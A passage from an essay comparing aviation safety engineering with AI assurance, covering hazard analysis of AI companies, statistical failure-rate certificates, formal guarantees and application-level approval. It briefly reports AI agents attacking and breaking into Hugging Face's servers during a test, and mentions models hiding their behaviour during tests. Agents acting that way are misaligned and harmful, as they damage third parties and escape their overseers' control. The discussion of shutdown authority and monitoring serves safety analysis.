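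The sceptics accept that some practices concerning people carry over, such as letting staff report mistakes without fear of punishment and training junior crew members to challenge a captain who is making an error. These practices don't depend on the system having a stated function or bounded domain, so an AI company could adopt them without first solving the technical problems in the table. They might have helped at OpenAI, where some staff had seen the agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

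### Hazard analysis of an AI company

Leveson's hazard-analysis method, STPA, also avoids many of the gaps in the table. It requires no failure rate, and it treats people and departments as parts of the system. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied it to an AI agent doing research inside a company and found causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss, such as security staff who lack the authority to enforce a shutdown. The study covered only one threat and did not analyze a real system. To indicate how much work the method takes, Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and correcting them early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

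In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company whose staff use coding agents. They based the company on regulations, research and the published policies of real developers.

Carlucci and colleagues first find that the published material names someone who can expand the use of a model before an audit is complete, but nobody who can reduce it. The material also mentions pausing or restricting a model without specifying who would do so. It describes controls such as sandboxes and access limits in some detail, but not who writes and updates the rules they enforce. The researchers stress that companies may have assigned these jobs internally without publishing that information.

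The second finding is that a correct order to stop an agent can still come too late. The responsible staff may recognise the danger but take too long to get a decision, or the warning may reach them late. The study appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's delays in stopping its agents.

Safeguards can also weaken without any single failure. Over several months, staff may grant exceptions to access rules, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of code reviewers while agents write more and more code. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they weaken every safeguard. A new model can have the same effect immediately if the monitors are still set up for the old one.

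The study has no operational data, so it does not show that any of this happens at a particular company. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would draw the system differently and might find other hazards. They don't rank the hazards they found, because they have no figures for how likely or severe each one is.

Both studies analyse one use of AI inside one kind of organisation, so the analysts have a specific environment to describe. The studies are good evidence that hazard analysis can reveal weaknesses in how a company manages its models, but they don't show that anyone could list all the hazards of a model that the public uses for many purposes.

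### A statistical certificate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want to give AI regulation something like aviation's numerical limits. They observe that the main regulatory frameworks require developers to manage risk, but none says what failure rate is acceptable. Their proposal has two stages. An authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. The developer then uses statistical tests to show that the system stays below the limit. (In the earlier calculation for runway images, δ had a different meaning.)

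Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with a car's emergency braking system, which uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians. The authority divides the permitted risk among several conditions:

P(total) ≈ Σ ωᵢ · P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ

Each εᵢ is a condition, such as glare, and ωᵢ is how often the car encounters it. Suppose the authority allows one failure in a million. The figures below are invented.

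| Condition | Share of driving | Failures per million in that condition | Contribution per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 5% | 4 | 0.2 |
| Scratched lens | 0.1% | 300 | 0.3 |
| Sensor noise | 100% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 0.9 |

The system passes, and the table also shows the developer where improvement would help most. Halving the failure rate for sensor noise would remove more risk than halving it for lens scratches, even though a scratch is far more dangerous when it occurs.

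Levy and Perl measure these rates with an existing method called RoMA. It makes many slightly altered copies of an image, runs the network on each, and records the highest confidence score the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, a standard formula gives the probability that a wrong answer's score will exceed a set threshold. A second method, gRoMA, repeats this for many images, averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error. Neither method needs access to the network's weights, so an outside body could run the test on a commercial model.

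Levy and Perl use aviation's limit of one in a billion as their example, but it would be hard to show with their method that a system meets that limit. With Hoeffding's inequality, supporting the claim at 99% confidence takes more than 2 × 10¹⁸ independent images, which would take over 70 years to test at a billion images a second. RoMA uses the normal distribution to estimate, from a much smaller sample, the probability of failures that never appeared in it. But a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, and a few thousand scores contain almost no information about whether the distribution is still normal that far out.

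RoMA has performed well at ordinary failure rates. On the small ACAS Xu networks, its estimates were within 1% of an exact method's. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

The method is also harder to apply to language models. When researchers added random typing errors to text, the scores often failed the test for a normal distribution, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, but an error of that size is more than a million times larger than one in a billion. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the conditions until the scores are normally distributed, for example by replacing words with similar ones instead of introducing typing errors. That may restore the guarantee, but it would not cover the typing errors that users will still make.

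The certificate also excludes deliberate attacks and inputs outside the stated conditions, which are two of the main concerns about general-purpose AI. The first stage of the proposal may be more useful than the second. It would require an authority to state publicly how much risk it accepts before the developer sees any test results, which would make it harder to adjust the standard to fit the model. But the authority can only choose a sensible limit once it knows what the system is for.

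### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes the more ambitious goal of quantitative guarantees about an AI system's behaviour. The guarantees would rest on a world model that describes the system's surroundings, a formal safety specification that defines what must not happen, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The British research agency ARIA has an associated programme called Safeguarded AI.

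The ACAS Xu work had all three on a small scale: equations for the aircraft's motion as the world model, the ten properties as specifications, and Reluplex as the verifier.

Bloomfield and Rushby treat the proposal as an exception to the weak methods they found elsewhere, but object that it covers only three of the eight steps: the environment, the safety requirements and verification. It leaves out hazard analysis, requirements validation and the overall safety case, which they consider the most important steps and the most likely to fail. They accept that these steps may be implicit in the proposal, but want developers to carry them out explicitly.

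The aviation cases support this objection. One of the ACAS Xu properties turned out to be unnecessary, and the 737 MAX's trim software would have passed verification if its specification had allowed it to rely on one sensor.

A world model is also harder to build for a chatbot than for aircraft. A few equations can describe two aircraft, but a model of everything a chatbot's users might do with its answers would have to describe much of human society. Formal guarantees therefore seem most promising for AI that controls a physical system whose behaviour engineers already understand, and they would not by themselves make a general-purpose assistant safe.

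### Assuring each application

The remaining option is to approve a particular use of a model instead of the model in general, which would restore the missing features. Heidy Khlaaf argued for this kind of approach in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), which extends the concept of an operating domain from self-driving cars to AI systems more widely. Once a developer has stated where and how a system will operate, assessors can examine that specific use for hazards.

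McDermid and colleagues call this "downstream" safety and contrast it with "upstream" work on what a model can do in any setting. They give the example of a humanoid robot, which faces different hazards and needs different safeguards in a care home than in a factory. In a care home, it must limit the force it uses on frail people who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the main requirement may be that maintenance staff can switch off its autonomy before they approach.

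They also explain why engineers find it hard to approve a component without knowing its use. One of them advised on an electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, fit one to the rear axle, or use another arrangement. Analysing all the possibilities was more complicated than analysing an actual car, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, University of York, 2025) sets out a structure for a safety case of this kind. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The top part covers who benefits from the system, who bears its risks and whether that is fair. The next part covers the whole system in its setting, and below it are arguments for each AI model. The argument takes a different form for a general-purpose model than for a model built for one purpose.

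Habli and colleagues illustrate the structure with models built for one purpose. One example is a satellite system that detects wildfires. The hazard analysis identifies two dangers, a missed fire and a false alarm that sends firefighters to the wrong place. The system must therefore locate a fire to within 200 metres, detect 95% of the active fires in its images, inform the emergency services within three hours of a fire starting, and raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month.

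In another example, hazard analysis led directly to a measurable improvement in a model that recommends doses of a drug to raise blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Sudden changes in the dose can be dangerous, and the model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. When the researchers changed its training to penalise such recommendations, the rate fell to 8%, which was still more than twice the clinicians' rate.

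The York researchers offer less for general-purpose models. They rely on the four kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues proposed, and say that this work is at an early stage. They do not claim that application-level safety is enough. Some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during a test, worry them in any context, and they want developers to show with high confidence that their models do not behave this way.

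McDermid and colleagues suggest how the two levels might be connected. Model developers would describe the general ways their models fail, such as performing poorly on data unlike the training data. Application developers would then work out what each failure could mean in their setting. For a self-driving car trained in France, they would ask whether German road signs differ enough to cause an unsafe manoeuvre. McDermid and colleagues present this as a subject for research, not a working method.

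### A model that only transcribes radio calls

Suppose a company wants to transcribe air traffic controllers' instructions with a general-purpose language model that accepts speech. The text would appear on a screen in front of a pilot, who would also hear the radio and repeat each important instruction back to the controller.

The company can now carry out the first five steps. The environment consists of the radio, its noise, the range of accents, controllers' standard phrases and a trained pilot. The requirement is to display each instruction to this aircraft accurately within two seconds. Engineers can find hazards using the standard prompts that McDermid and colleagues describe for a hazard and operability study, plus one for timing.

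| Prompt | What could go wrong | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | An instruction does not appear | The screen shows that the controller spoke and no text followed |
| Commission | The model writes an instruction that nobody gave | The system ignores text when the radio is silent |
| Other than | The screen shows 3,000 feet instead of 5,000 | Software compares the text with the pilot's spoken reply |
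| Late | The text appears after the pilot has acted | The system deletes instructions that are too old |

Requirements validation might also reveal that, after months of accurate text, the pilot may read the screen and stop listening carefully to the radio. This is a hazard because the company could no longer count on the pilot to catch every error, much as Boeing should not have counted on 737 MAX crews to respond immediately.

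The design can include a guard, made of ordinary software, that would accept only the aircraft's call sign and instructions in a fixed format, with headings from 1 to 360 degrees and altitudes within the aircraft's range. The model may be able to produce other text, such as a poem or an explanation of a chemical reaction, but the guard would keep it off the screen. A different speech system should transcribe the pilot's reply, because the same model might transcribe a number incorrectly both times.

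The company can also test the system. If the safety assessment allows one wrong altitude on the screen per 100,000 instructions, the company would need about 300,000 independent instructions without such an error, by the 3/n rule. If it could show that the guard catches nine wrong altitudes in ten, it would need only 30,000 error-free instructions to test the model. It would also have to keep the same version of the model, or repeat the tests if the supplier replaced it.

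This restores most of the features in the table. The model has one function, a known environment, a measurable error and fixed weights. The screen can safely go blank because the pilot can still hear the radio. An aviation authority could assess the result as part of the aircraft. The same approach could work for many other uses where ordinary software can restrict what the model receives and what its output can affect.

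### Harms outside the application

Approving the transcription system would not show whether the same model is safe in other uses. Someone else could ask it to help with a cyberattack or a weapon. A company could connect it to software tools and run it as an agent. Thieves could copy its weights and remove its safeguards. None of these harms involves the cockpit, so the aviation authority would have no reason to examine them.

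Some harms can also occur before an application exists to approve. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A rule that covered only finished applications would not have applied to the incident.

Problems can build up across applications too. If 50 airports bought transcription systems based on the same model, each system could pass its own assessment, but a fault in the model could affect all 50 on the same day. Bloomfield and Rushby add that minor harms may become intolerable when a model repeats them on a vast scale. An assessor who examines one application at a time may find each acceptable.

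Application-level approval works least well for a general assistant or an agent with broad internet access, because an operating domain that covers everything such a system might do rules out very little. For these uses, developers still depend on arguments about the model and its containment. The inability argument has already failed for the most capable models in cybersecurity, and the 2026 incidents showed how hard containment can be.

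### Who can refuse approval

The technical methods also depend on an institution that can act on the results. An aviation authority can refuse a certificate without proving that the aircraft is dangerous.

AI law generally works differently from aviation law. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer does not need a certificate from the European Commission before releasing a general-purpose model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models, including by fining developers and ordering them to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act also provides for assessments before sale in high-risk uses such as recruitment and policing, but Levy and Perl cite legal scholars who criticise it for letting providers largely certify themselves.

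California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that assess catastrophic risks. In September 2026, several large companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so the government cannot use it to stop a company from releasing a model.

Publication alone may not show whether safeguards work. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers also disclose operating data, such as how long staff take to respond to an alert and how many exceptions to the access rules are in force. Developers would publish summaries and give the full figures to an auditor in confidence. This would bring AI oversight closer to aviation's reporting of in-service problems, but the auditor could do little without the power to demand changes.

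Responsibility is also divided among authorities. McDermid and colleagues note that a maritime authority would be responsible for an AI system that plans a ship's voyage. That authority knows about ships but would have difficulty judging the general-purpose model inside the system. Another authority might have to judge the same model again for use in hospitals.

Commercial pressure can support or weaken all these arrangements. In a 2020 interview-based study, *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, Will Hunt found little evidence that aviation companies were competing by cutting back on safety in their use of AI, as many people fear AI companies will. He found some evidence of a long, slow competition to be safer. He attributed this partly to aviation's extensive safety regulation, which had also slowed the industry's adoption of AI.

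AI companies do not have the same incentives as airlines. An airliner crash is public, investigators usually find its cause, and many of the victims are the airline's customers. Harm from a general-purpose model may be hard to trace, and it may fall on people who never chose to use the product. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, although Hugging Face was not using them. Drones pose a similar problem for people on the ground, and aviation authorities set a limit on that risk instead of relying on the operator's customers to demand one.
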